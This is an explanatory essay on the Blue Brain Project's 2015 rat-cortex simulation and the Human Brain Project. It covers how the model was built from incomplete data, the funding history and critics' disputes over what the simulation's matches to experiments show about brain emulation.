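# The Blue Brain Project's rat cortex simulation and the limits of building a brain from its parts

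## The Blue Brain Project and the idea of emulating a brain

The Blue Brain Project was a Swiss research programme that built detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. It ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Its best-known product, published in *Cell* in 2015, is a model of about 31,000 neurons from a block of rat cortex smaller than a third of a cubic millimetre. Markram had announced a much larger aim, a working model of the whole human brain, and writers on brain emulation and the future of AI have treated the project as evidence that this is possible. Whether it supports that claim depends on what the team built and on what "copying a brain" means.

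A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. It receives them through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along another fibre, the axon. Where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite, the two can form a synapse. A signal arriving at the synapse releases chemicals that change the voltage of the receiving cell. Pores in the cell's membrane, called ion channels, open and close with the voltage and let charged atoms through. When enough channels open together, the neuron fires a brief pulse called a spike. According to Markram (2012), the human brain has 89 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

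The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, involved in perception, movement and thought. It has six layers, each with its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. Markram's first target was a column, a cylinder of neocortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall, which he compared to the processor in a laptop. Neuroscientists were still arguing about how large such columns are and where they lie.

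Markram's method was bottom-up modelling. The modeller measures the parts and their interactions, assembles them in software and observes what the whole does, without first assuming what it computes. The science journalist Waldrop reported in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (2012) that Markram started with ion channels, because they determine when a neuron fires, and moved to the next level only once everything worked at that one. He filled gaps with educated guesses until experiments supplied the data. Markram argued that this detail was needed because a modeller who abstracts the biology away cannot know whether the model's behaviour has anything to do with the brain's.

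Most computational neuroscientists take the opposite approach to the Blue Brain Project, using very simple model neurons to try to explain some function, such as pattern recognition. At a meeting in Bern in January 2012, many of them told Markram that a fully detailed model might be no easier to understand than a real brain. This objection is serious if the aim is to understand the brain, but much weaker if the aim is to build a working copy. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, made a criticism that applies to both aims. She argued in Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (2015) that since nobody can measure everything, modellers will have to estimate or invent many details, and the result will be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

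### Simulation and emulation

Most of the vocabulary for discussing a working copy of a brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report calls a model a simulation if it has only some of a system's properties, and an emulation if it has all the relevant ones. An emulation has to produce the right outward results through the same internal causes as the original system, while a simulation may produce them by any means.

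They also give a stricter version in symbols. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X(t) and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No brain model could meet this standard exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two almost identical copies soon drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

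A whole brain emulation is a model of an entire brain that reproduces everything relevant to how it works. The hypothesis is that a complete database of the brain's low-level parts, together with the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, would be enough to build one without a theory of the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom present emulation as the logical conclusion of detailed modelling like Blue Brain's, though they concede that modellers need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test the result.

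The difficulty is deciding what counts as "relevant". Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its memory and processor but ignores the electronics inside the chips, because nothing the user cares about depends on them. Emulating a brain is feasible only if a similar cut-off exists somewhere between atoms and behaviour, below which the modeller can replace the details with a simpler rule.

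Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which the cut-off might lie, from abstract information processing at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. A level 3 model follows only the average activity of groups of neurons. A level 4 model, the spiking network, tracks when each neuron fires and how the state of each synapse changes, but reduces the cell itself to a very simple unit, such as one that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold.

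Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the types and states of the ion channels, the ion concentrations, and the currents and voltages across the membrane. Modellers usually work at this level with a compartment model, which divides a neuron into short electrical segments and computes the voltage in each. Blue Brain's neurons belong at this level. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites (the substances that cells use and produce) and of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses). Models at deeper levels need more computing power but require less understanding of what the parts are for.

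The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In an informal poll, participants roughly agreed that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought a more abstract model might do, and two others thought that levels 8 or 9, which describe the states and positions of protein complexes, might be necessary at least at first. By the majority's estimate, Blue Brain was working at about the right level. But the poll recorded the opinions of a small group of invited experts, and their answer was not based on an experiment.

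### From one column to a human brain

Markram came to EPFL in 2002 with a strong reputation as an experimenter. He had shown that a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the timing of incoming and outgoing spikes. He was no longer satisfied with single discoveries and wanted to pool everybody's results in one model. The university's president, Patrick Aebischer, wanted to build up computing and biomedical research. "Henry gave us an excuse to buy a Blue Gene," Aebischer told Waldrop, referring to IBM's new supercomputer. EPFL and IBM signed the agreement that launched the project in June 2005.

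The team began with data that Markram and his students had been collecting since the 1990s from some 20,000 experiments on rat cortex. By the end of 2005 they had a model of a single neuron. According to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*, a first column made of simplified neurons followed in the summer of 2006, and in November 2007 the team announced an initial model of the rat column, with about 10,000 neurons. Markram wrote that when the researchers gave the model a simulated electrical pulse in 2008, spikes travelled between the layers and oscillated, much as they do in living slices of tissue.

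By early 2012 the team had simulated a hundred connected columns. Kevan Martin, co-director of the Institute for Neuroinformatics in Zurich, objected that the simulated tissue had no input from sense organs and no output to other parts of the brain, and that it did almost nothing interesting.

Markram's public forecasts changed considerably between 2006 and 2009. In a May 2006 lecture reported in Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the human model "may not be completed in our lifetime". He correctly predicted that the rat column would take up to two more years. His promise of a human brain within a decade dates from July 2009, when he gave the talk *Supercomputing the brain's secrets* at the TEDGlobal conference. He opened by describing the mission as a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain, and closed with "We can do it within 10 years". He added that if it worked,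 the team would send a hologram to talk to the TED audience.

In his *Scientific American* article of June 2012, he was a little more careful, writing that scientists "could be running" the first simulations of the human brain by the end of the decade, once supercomputers were fast enough. A chart printed with the article put a complete rodent brain at 2014 and a complete human brain at 2023. Both dates followed the expected growth of computing power, with no visible allowance for the time needed to measure what goes into the model.

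The money for simulating a human brain was to come from the European Union, which announced in December 2009 that it would put about €1 billion into each of two ten-year "Flagship" projects. Markram organised a bid called the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose in January 2013, and work started that October. Its purpose, as listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, was to understand the human brain and its diseases and "ultimately to emulate its computational ...". Blue Brain's staff took a leading part, while Blue Brain continued as a separate EPFL project with Swiss funding.

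Within a year, in July 2014, several hundred scientists (nearly 800 by Nautilus' later count) sent the Commission an open letter asking for a review of the project's governance and science, and for an independent steering committee. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize that year for research on brain function, was among the signatories. He objected to starting a huge simulation without clear hypotheses, since to simulate a brain "one has to start with some hypothesis about how it works".

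A mediation committee of 27 members reported in March 2015. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) lists its scientific recommendations: set achievable long-term goals, do fewer things, bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back in, open part of the budget to outside groups, and describe the mission accurately to the public. The consortium accepted them in full. It also changed its leadership in 2015, and Markram, who had founded the project, stopped directing it. Katrin Amunts was the project's scientific director from 2016 until it ended in 2023.

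Markram continued to lead Blue Brain, which published its *Cell* paper in October 2015 and went on modelling rodent tissue until the end of 2024. The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, took over its tools and models and opened in March 2025. It offers virtual laboratories where researchers can build and simulate pieces of brain.

### Two projects, two budgets

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project got their core funding from different places, though they are often treated as one project. Nautilus wrote that Blue Brain "became" the Human Brain Project in 2013. Even the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation's *Swiss Roadmap for Research Infrastructures in view of the 2021–2024 ERI Dispatch* (2019) describes Blue Brain as part of the European flagship.

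The Swiss federal government funded Blue Brain through the ETH Board, which oversees the country's federal institutes of technology. In 2011 the board endorsed the project after a review by four experts, two of them outspoken sceptics, and asked parliament for 75 million Swiss francs for 2013 to 2016. Waldrop reported that the request was more than ten times the project's budget at the time. The request averaged nearly 19 million francs a year. For 2017 to 2020 the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation lists Blue Brain among the infrastructures the board supports, but gives only their combined cost, about 531 million francs. There appears to be no published official total for the project's two decades, so any single figure for its cost is an estimate or a confusion with the European sum.

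Swissinfo's *New deal confirms Human Brain Project funding* gives the project's headline budget as €1 billion over ten years. The introduction to the Society for Neuroscience's interview *Daniel Pasini, Policy and Programme Officer at the European Commission* (2014) gives an estimated budget of €1.2 billion. The first instalment from Brussels was up to €54 million, according to Swissinfo.

The project received €607 million. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, this included €406 million from the EU as well as contributions from partner institutions. Pipa and colleagues describe the entire €607 million as EU funding, which looks like a mistake. The total was about two fifths less than the planned billion, which may explain some of the gap between what the project promised and what it achieved.

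### The closing accounts

Blue Brain declared its mission accomplished in 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that this meant the team had overcome most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains, and of parts of rat and human brains. Compared with the talk of 2009, the species had changed, and the project was delivering a method of building a brain rather than a brain. The 2012 chart had placed the whole-mouse model in 2014, but in its last year the project still wrote that it "aims to deliver" one, with detailed models for most regions and simplified ones for the less known areas.

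The Blue Brain Project reports producing around 300 papers and more than 18 million lines of code, and the team put its data and models on an open platform. In September 2023 it released a model of part of the rat's cortex with over 4 million detailed neurons. This was more than a hundred times the size of the 2015 model, but had only about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as the human brain simulation planned for that year in Markram's chart. The project also says its tissue models are averages and do not reproduce any specific brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, such a model could at best be developed into an emulation of a typical mouse, not a particular mouse.

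The Commission's assessment of the Human Brain Project was more favourable. Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five outside experts, credit the project with over 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of the human brain, personalised models for epilepsy surgery that were then in a clinical trial, and EBRAINS, a shared digital platform for brain research. The project exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets. These are achievements of the programme as reshaped by the 2015 mediation, and the panel largely judged that version of it.

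The same experts are much more reserved about the original ambition. They write that linking the microscopic scale of the brain to behaviour "is still in its early phase", and that simulating large models cell by cell is out of reach for most researchers. They describe an alternative that needs far less computing, which is to model the combined activity of whole populations of neurons. The project's simulations of entire human brains used this approach, which is level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, one step more abstract than the range the Oxford workshop thought an emulation would need.

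## How the 2015 model was built from incomplete data

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, *Cell*, 2015) models a block of cortex that handles touch signals from the hind legs of two-week-old male rats. Nobody could measure every cell and synapse in the block, so the researchers measured a sample and used rules to fill in the rest. Their central claim is that sparse measurements, when combined, are enough to predict a dense circuit. The cell shapes rest on the most data, while the wiring and synapse strengths are mostly inferred.

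### Cells

The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of cortex 0.3 millimetres thick and labelled them with a stain. Only 2,052 took up the stain well enough for experts to sort them by shape, and the team could digitally trace only 1,009 of those in three dimensions. The team used these cells and published reports to distinguish 55 shapes of neuron.

Experts sorted the cells by eye. To check their work, the team wrote a program that assigned cells to types from measurements of the cells' branches. Twelve of the 55 types had too few examples to test. For the other 43, the program's assignments matched the experts' about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% when the team shuffled the labels. The match rose to around 90% for inhibitory cells (those that make the receiving neuron less likely to fire) once the team merged similar types from different layers. So the types are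 real groupings, but some are hard to tell apart.

Slicing the tissue cut through many branches, so the team had to repair the tracings. To replace a severed dendrite, a program used the cell's intact dendrites to estimate how likely a branch was to continue, fork or end at each distance from the cell body, then grew a new branch at random using those probabilities. To replace a severed axon, it copied an intact branch from another cell of the same type. The team then created more cell shapes by combining the dendrites of one excitatory cell (a cell that makes others more likely to fire) with the axon of another, stretching or shrinking cells by up to 5%, and making clones with randomly altered branch lengths and angles. Three rare types had no usable tracings, so the team borrowed cells from neighbouring layers. It left out two known types from layer 6 because the stains were too poor.

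This part of the cortex has no visible column boundaries, so the team set the block's width by convention. They placed model cells in a cylinder and widened it until the density of dendrites at the centre levelled off, at a radius of 0.21 millimetres. The block is a six-sided prism with the same cross-sectional area and a height of 2.08 millimetres, which gives it a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres.

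Published counts of neurons in rat cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team counted again in six animals and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre, which gives the model roughly 31,000 neurons. The method worked as intended here, since a new measurement resolved a conflict between two kinds of data.

The proportions of the cell types are less certain. Stains showed that 87% of the neurons were excitatory and 13% inhibitory, but the share of each shape within those two groups came from the 2,052 classified cells. Experimenters do not pick cells at random, and Markram and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a bias. As a test, they compared the number of cells carrying certain chemical markers at each depth in the model and in real tissue. Excluding two of the seven markers, the counts correlated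 at r = 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

### Electrical behaviour

The team injected standard pulses of current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns, ten for inhibitory neurons and one for excitatory neurons. Most inhibitory shapes occur with several firing patterns, so combining shape with pattern gives 207 types. Each of the 13 excitatory shapes has only one pattern, which leaves 194 inhibitory types. The team estimated how common these inhibitory types are from 511 cells, fewer than three per type on average, and had to pool cells from different layers for some shapes.

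Each model neuron has about 260 compartments, with up to 13 types of ion channel. The current through one type of channel follows a standard equation:

I = g × mˣ × hʸ × (V − E)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The variables m and h run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channel's gates are open, while x and y are the numbers of gates. The channels' maximum conductance in that stretch of membrane is g, which depends on how many channels are there. The modellers took their descriptions of the gates' behaviour from earlier experiments, some of them on other tissues and animals. For one potassium current, they used a 1982 study of bullfrog neurons.

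Nobody had measured g for every channel in every type of cell, so the team searched for values that worked. A program tried about a thousand sets of values at a time in a model neuron. It scored features of the response, such as the height and frequency of the spikes, by how many standard deviations they lay from the real cells' average. It then bred new sets from the best ones for 100 to 200 generations.

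This search produced only 14 electrical models, ten inhibitory and four excitatory. Six of the inhibitory models were adaptations of the other four, with one or two extra types of potassium channel. The team transplanted the 14 sets of values into the other cell shapes and discarded model neurons that behaved too differently from real ones. According to the paper's main text, this screening used stimuli that were not used in the fitting, and about 40% of the models passed. The supplement describes an easier test, in which the team reran one of the fitting protocols on each new shape and accepted errors up to five times as large as the original model's, or larger for some features. This left 121,231 model neurons, whose variety comes mostly from their shapes.

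The simulation also simplifies the axon by computing the voltage in only its first 60 micrometres. A spike then reaches each synapse after a delay that depends on the distance.

### Wiring

No map existed of which neurons connect in this tissue, so the project inferred almost all of the wiring. Once the model cells were in place, a program searched for appositions, places where one cell's axon passes close enough to another's dendrite to allow a synapse. It found about 638 million per block. If all of these became synapses, nearly every pair of neighbouring neurons would connect, some through far too many synapses. In real cortex most pairs are unconnected, and connected pairs usually share several synapses.

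Reimann, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, found that deleting appositions by simple statistical pruning did not reproduce this pattern. Three steps in sequence did:

- General pruning deletes a random fraction of all appositions, which removes the connections with too many synapses.
- Multi-synapse pruning deletes connections that have too few appositions left.
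- Plasticity pruning deletes more connections at random, until the spacing of synapses along the axon and the share of connected pairs match measurements. The reasoning is that the cortex keeps some possible connections in reserve for rewiring.

The algorithm needs little data. It uses the average density of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form. It also uses the relation between the average numbers of appositions and synapses in a connection, for as many cell types as possible.

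Pruning leaves 36.7 million synapses, about 6% of the appositions. These form 8.1 million connections, with an average of 4.5 synapses each. A block of 31,375 neurons could have about 984 million one-way connections, so the model contains fewer than 1% of the possible connections. The average neuron sends signals to 255 others.

The total number of synapses is weak evidence that the algorithm chose the right ones. The model cells have about 350 metres of axon in total, and once the team has set the density of boutons along it, the number of synapses hardly depends on which neurons they connect. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* describes a later model that uses the same kind of pruning. In that model, bouton densities correlated with the measured values at 0.909, and synapses per connection at 0.992. The pruning used both sets of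 measurements as targets, so these correlations show only that the algorithm met them.

Markram and colleagues had an independent check on the total number of synapses. They assumed that dendrites carry 1.1 synapses per micrometre and inferred from the unfilled space that fibres from outside the block form another 147 million synapses, making 184 million in all. In a parallel study, they counted individual synapses in cortex with an electron microscope and found 0.63 per cubic micrometre, which scales up to 182 million for the block.

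The agreement is close, but it mostly tests the assumed density of synapses on dendrites, because outside fibres account for 80% of the predicted total. It also cannot show that any particular connection is right, because reassigning every synapse to a different pair of neurons would change the circuit but leave the total at 184 million.

Experiments on particular cell types provide better evidence for the wiring. The algorithm reproduced the numbers and locations of synapses for every type of connection that experimenters had studied, and the paper lists other measured properties that it matched, including connection probabilities. These measurements are averages for pairs of cell types, so they support the claim that the model is typical of this tissue but do not show whether its wiring matches that of any actual rat.

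### The strength of the synapses

The 55 shapes allow 3,025 pairings of a sending and a receiving type, and the algorithm produced connections for 1,941 of them. For most of these pairings, nobody had measured the synaptic conductance, the strength of a synapse's electrical effect on the receiving cell.

The team began with connections for which experimenters had published both the conductance and the resulting voltage change at the cell body. With the published conductances, the model produced voltage changes that were too small. The team suspected that experimenters had underestimated the conductances, because an electrode at the cell body cannot fully control the voltage far out on the dendrites and so misses part of the current. For nine types of connection, the team raised the conductances until the model's voltage changes matched the measured ones. This required increasing excitatory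 conductances about threefold and inhibitory ones about twofold.

The explanation is plausible, and Markram and colleagues cite two other studies that found errors of similar size. But we cannot tell from the fit alone whether the measurements or the model neurons were wrong. Signals in the model fade faster along the long upper dendrites of layer 5 cells than they did in a published experiment, which would also make voltage changes at the cell body too small. The team attributed this difference to age. The experiment used adult rats, which have thicker dendrites, and model cells with dendrites of adult thickness matched the published result.

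For the remaining connections, the team used averages of the corrected values for four broad classes: excitatory to excitatory, excitatory to inhibitory, inhibitory to excitatory, and inhibitory to inhibitory. All connections between inhibitory cells, for example, have the same average conductance, with random variation around it. The team tested the averages on ten other connection types and found a correlation of 0.6 between the simulated and measured voltage changes. By the usual statistical reading, the model accounts for a little over a third of the variation among those ten. The nine fitted types and the ten test types make up 1% of the 1,941 connection types.

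Over a rapid series of spikes, some synapses also grow stronger and others weaker. The team sorted the synapses into six classes using five rules drawn from experiments. The fifth rule assigns any connection without data to the most common class.

According to the paper's abstract, the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". This is true of the later experiments on the whole circuit, but the team had already tuned the ion channels and the nine conductances while building the parts.

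### What the model leaves out

Markram and colleagues call the model a first draft and list what is missing from it. It has no blood vessels, no glia (the cells that support neurons and regulate the chemistry around them), and no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. It also lacks neuromodulation, so chemicals such as dopamine cannot change how whole groups of cells behave. The synapses vary from moment to moment but have no long-term plasticity, so the circuit cannot learn.

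The largest gap is the missing input from outside the block. The team calculated that outside fibres form 147 million synapses in it, but the model does not include the neurons that would send signals through them. The team partly compensated by raising the rate at which excitatory synapses inside the block release transmitter on their own. In many experiments, it also injected a steady current into the cell bodies.

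The model included one real pathway, from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Data for the hind-leg region were scarce, so the team instead used the density of thalamic fibres in the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers.

Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation to follow the same rule as the original when it receives the same input. The block in the *Cell* paper lacks the source of about 80% of its synapses, so most of that input is missing. Even if every part inside the block were correct, the team could not have run it under the conditions in a living rat.

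### Comparison with measured wiring

The most direct test of the central claim is to compare the predicted wiring with traced wiring. Shortly before the *Cell* paper appeared, Kasthuri and colleagues (2015) published a complete electron-microscope reconstruction of a tiny piece of mouse cortex. Their results counted against a simple version of Peters' rule, the idea that neurons form synapses in proportion to how often their fibres come close. Axons that already had one synapse on a dendrite were more likely to have others on it than the rule would suggest.

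Markram and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on 50 of their layer 6 neurons and got comparable results. The number of synapses from an axon had almost no correlation (0.05) with the number of its other appositions on the same cell. Within a cylinder around its main dendrite, each neuron also received an average of 71 extra synapses from axons that already had one there, significantly more than when the team placed the synapses at random.

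The match counts in the algorithm's favour because the team had not fitted it to Kasthuri's data. But the team attributes the result to multi-synapse pruning, which deletes weak connections and so leaves the remaining synapses in clusters. The comparison therefore supports only the pruning rule and does not test which neurons the algorithm connects.

The MICrONS project has since produced a much larger map. It recorded the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse and then mapped about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with electron microscopes. Its main papers, published in 2025, reported that neurons connect selectively, in ways that closeness does not explain. Many inhibitory cells connected more to certain kinds of excitatory neuron than to others in the same space. Excitatory neurons that responded to similar visual features connected with each other more often than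 the proximity of their fibres would predict.

Blue Brain's method could in principle accommodate the first kind of selectivity. The algorithm handles each pairing of cell types separately, so better data on those pairings would improve its predictions. The second kind is a much bigger problem because the algorithm has no information about what any neuron responds to. Within a pairing of types, it selects connections by the positions of the fibres and by chance. Two model cells of the same type with similar surroundings are therefore interchangeable, but in the mouse their connections would depend partly on what each cell responds to.

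The MICrONS tissue came from the visual cortex of an adult mouse, while Blue Brain modelled the touch cortex of two-week-old rats, whose axons had not finished growing. Some of the selectivity in the mouse may develop after that age, through experience. The MICrONS results therefore show that cell shapes and average synapse counts are not enough to predict the wiring of a mature cortex, but they do not prove that the 2015 wiring is wrong for the tissue it represents.

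Even a map of this size does not solve the problem of missing input. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* uses the MICrONS wiring as its reference for real cortex, and includes only connections between neurons whose cell bodies are both inside the mapped volume. Many of the axons in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from cells elsewhere in the brain, and identifying those cells would require a map large enough to include them.

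## What the simulations reproduced and what critics disputed

Markram's team ran the finished model on a supercomputer and compared its electrical activity with recordings from brain slices and living animals. EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) announced that the virtual tissue matched "a number of experiments on the brain". Most of these matches are qualitative, and the team had to choose the conditions under which the model ran. The argument over the paper is largely about how much such matches prove.

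### The calcium experiment

When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows into the end of the axon from the surrounding fluid and triggers the release of transmitter. With less calcium in the fluid, the synapse more often fails to release transmitter. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with 2 millimolar (mM) calcium. The fluid in a living brain has about half as much. Published measurements range from 0.9 to 1.1 mM, and the concentration rises to 1.2 or 1.3 mM as the animal falls asleep.

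The team built a virtual slice seven blocks wide and 0.23 millimetres thick, with 139,834 neurons. They injected each cell with a steady current, about 90% of what it needed to fire. At 2 mM calcium the neurons fired together in bursts about once a second, but at 1 mM they fired irregularly and out of step.

Markram and colleagues then tried the same thing in real tissue. They cut 12 slices of touch cortex from two young rats and laid them on an array of 60 electrodes. They raised the potassium in the fluid from 2.5 to 6.25 mM, which makes neurons more excitable, much as the injected current does in the model. They recorded first at 1 mM calcium, where two slices produced sparse bursts, and then at 2 mM, where nine burst regularly. In the standard fluid, which has 2 mM calcium but less potassium, only one slice burst, so high calcium alone was not enough.

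This is the best evidence in the paper, because the team predicted how the whole circuit would behave and then ran an experiment that could have contradicted the prediction. But the test is coarse, because recordings at only two calcium levels cannot show whether real slices switch abruptly, or at what level. The slices were also at 22°C, while the model's ion channels ran as if at 34°C. The burst rate is hard to compare too, because the supplement gives an average interval of 1.59 seconds between bursts and an average rate of 0.98 bursts per second, but an interval of 1.59 seconds would mean only 0.63 per second.

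In the model, the switch happens because some synapses depend on calcium more than others. The team took these differences from published measurements and used an average for synapse types that had no data. As calcium falls, synapses between excitatory cells weaken sharply, while those between excitatory cells and basket cells, which are inhibitory neurons that target the cell body, weaken less. Lowering the calcium from 2 to 1.3 mM therefore shifts the balance by a factor of about 3.5 in favour of inhibition. The sharp change in the whole circuit's activity emerged from the simulation, although the team had built in the calcium dependence of the synapses.

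All 42 of the team's versions of the block showed the same transition. In versions based on measurements from five different animals, it occurred at calcium concentrations between 1.23 and 1.31 mM. When the team set each version at the same distance from its own transition, most of the differences in response timing disappeared. Markram and colleagues suggest that small anatomical differences between animals may affect how their cortex behaves, and that a slight adjustment in calcium could compensate for them.

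Calcium also changed how the model responded to input from the thalamus. At 2 mM, a single spike in as few as four thalamic fibres set off an all-or-nothing response that spread across seven connected blocks. At 1.25 mM, the response stayed local and grew with the number of active fibres. This graded response is much more useful for sensing, because a cortex that responded the same way to every touch could not tell one touch from another.

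### Comparisons with living animals

The team next tried to repeat four published findings, mostly from living animals. They chose recent studies whose stimuli and analysis they could reasonably imitate. They kept the model's internal parameters fixed throughout, a strategy they call "zero tweak".

The first study had recorded from the whisker region of anaesthetised adult rats while moving a single whisker. The team imitated this by making 60 thalamic fibres spike once at the same moment, and repeated the test 200 times. As in the animals, some neurons fired more, others fired less (an "off" response) and others did not respond. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first. But the model produced fewer "off" responses than the animals did.

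The second comparison was with a theory about why neurons in living cortex often fire almost independently, even though they share many inputs. Renart and colleagues had shown in 2010 that strongly correlated excitation can coexist with nearly independent firing if inhibition follows the excitation closely and cancels it. The detailed model reproduced this behavior, although the team had not designed it to. Its neurons fired when excitation briefly exceeded inhibition, usually for less than 10 milliseconds.

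The third was a study of rat touch cortex by Luczak and colleagues (2007). In sleeping or anaesthetised animals, cortical neurons alternate between active "up" states and silent "down" states. Luczak's team found that after an up state began, groups of three neurons tended to fire in a repeating order with precise delays. The Blue Brain model also produced these triplets more often than chance would predict. But the model does not produce up and down states, so the Blue Brain team triggered activity by stimulating 20 thalamic fibres. Luczak's team had studied spontaneous activity, so the two experiments were somewhat different. Markram and colleagues speculate that up and down states may depend on things missing from the model, such as two-way signalling with the thalamus, signals from other cortical areas or neuromodulators.

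The last comparison was with a study by Okun and colleagues (2015), who had divided neurons into "choristers", which fire along with the surrounding population, and "soloists", which do not. The team simulated 800 seconds of spontaneous activity and found both, with somewhat more choristers than in the animals. In the model, the soloists were mostly inhibitory cells and the choristers mostly excitatory ones.

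### The dispute over tuning

*Markram's Electric Gland* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, explained the phrase "without parameter tuning" in the paper's abstract as meaning without artificial adjustments "to make it work the way it should work". Most readers would probably understand it the same way. Apart from the earlier correction of the synaptic conductances, the description is fair, because the team did not change any cell or synapse to improve any of the four matches.

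The team still had to choose how much calcium and current to use. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, a later study of the same model, reports that the model reproduces several properties of living cortex with 1.25 mM calcium and an average current of around 100% of each cell's firing threshold. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics*, which reuses the 2015 circuit, describes the current as making up for missing long-range connections and neuromodulators.

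The calcium level matters because the team ran all the animal comparisons close to the transition between synchronous and irregular firing. The triplets disappeared when they lowered the calcium to 1.0 mM, and the model also lost its soloists and choristers further into the irregular regime. Yet 1.0 mM is in the middle of the range the paper reports for living animals, while 1.25 mM corresponds to an animal falling asleep.

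Markram and colleagues list among the model's predictions that the effects they examined appear only near the transition, and they suggest that living cortex operates there. They may be right, and experimenters could test the idea. But the same result could arise if the calcium setting compensates for an error elsewhere in the model, such as synapses that are slightly too strong. The argument would be much stronger if the team had fixed the calcium and current in advance from measurements in living animals and found the same matches.

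The paper is also inconsistent about which circuit it used. According to the main text, all the tests used one arbitrarily chosen version of the average block, but according to a figure caption, the soloist comparison used a different version, based on one animal and run at 1.27 mM. Since all versions behaved similarly, the choice of version probably made little difference, but the inconsistency weakens the claim that one unchanged model passed every test.

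### What a match can show

Very different circuits can produce the same activity. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004) by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit in the crustacean nervous system. Versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. The Blue Brain simulation has 31,000 cells, so far more combinations of these properties could produce the same activity.

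A match between simulation and experiment is informative only to the extent that a wrong model would have failed to produce it. The 42 versions of the Blue Brain block differ in their individual connections, and some differ in cell density and layer thickness, but they all have the same transition. The team rightly presents this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also means that we cannot use the transition to determine which of the 42 wirings is closest to a real rat's.

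The model represents the hind-leg area of the cortex in two-week-old rats, but many of the findings it reproduced came from adults, other cortical regions and sometimes other species. Markram and colleagues were surprised that it reproduced them and concluded that the phenomena come from fundamental properties of the cortex. If so, the phenomena do not depend on many of the details specific to that area in young rats, and reproducing them is weak evidence that the model has those details right.

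The team replies that the model passed many different tests, from cell staining and synapse counts to the activity of the whole circuit. A large mistake in cell density or connectivity would probably have shown up somewhere. The activity also depends to some extent on the circuit's composition. When the researchers silenced the upper layers, the network moved towards synchronous firing, and silencing the deep layers had the opposite effect. Silencing basket cells had a stronger effect than silencing other inhibitory types. The tests can therefore detect gross errors, but they are much less able to detect errors in individual connections or several errors that cancel out.

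### Reactions to the paper

The paper did little to settle the argument behind the 2014 open letter. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown in Lisbon, told the journal *Science* that he found nothing striking in the paper "except that it was a lot of work". Moritz Helmstaedter, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, told *Science* that there were "no real findings". ZME Science also quoted him as saying that "putting together lots and lots of data does not create new science".

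Helmstaedter's objection goes too far. Combining the data exposed a conflict between published cell counts and synapse counts, which new measurements resolved, and the calcium prediction led to a new experiment. These are findings, though modest ones for a ten-year project. Mainen's objection, a judgement about importance, is harder to refute because networks of much simpler neurons had already shown that changing the balance between excitation and inhibition changes a circuit's state.

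Markram argues that researchers can use the model to do experiments that would be very difficult in tissue. In one example from the paper, the team tested how well single cells in layer 5 could distinguish two nearby stimuli. Many could do so when the stimuli were 0.15 millimetres apart, and a few could at 0.05 millimetres. The timing of a cell's first spike distinguished the stimuli better than the number of spikes did, and cells performed best near the transition. Experimenters could test these specific predictions. Such experiments need care, however. Cells in some parts of the block did better than cells in others, in a pattern that varied between versions of the model. Most of this unevenness disappeared when the team surrounded the block with six others, so the edges of the model had caused much of it.

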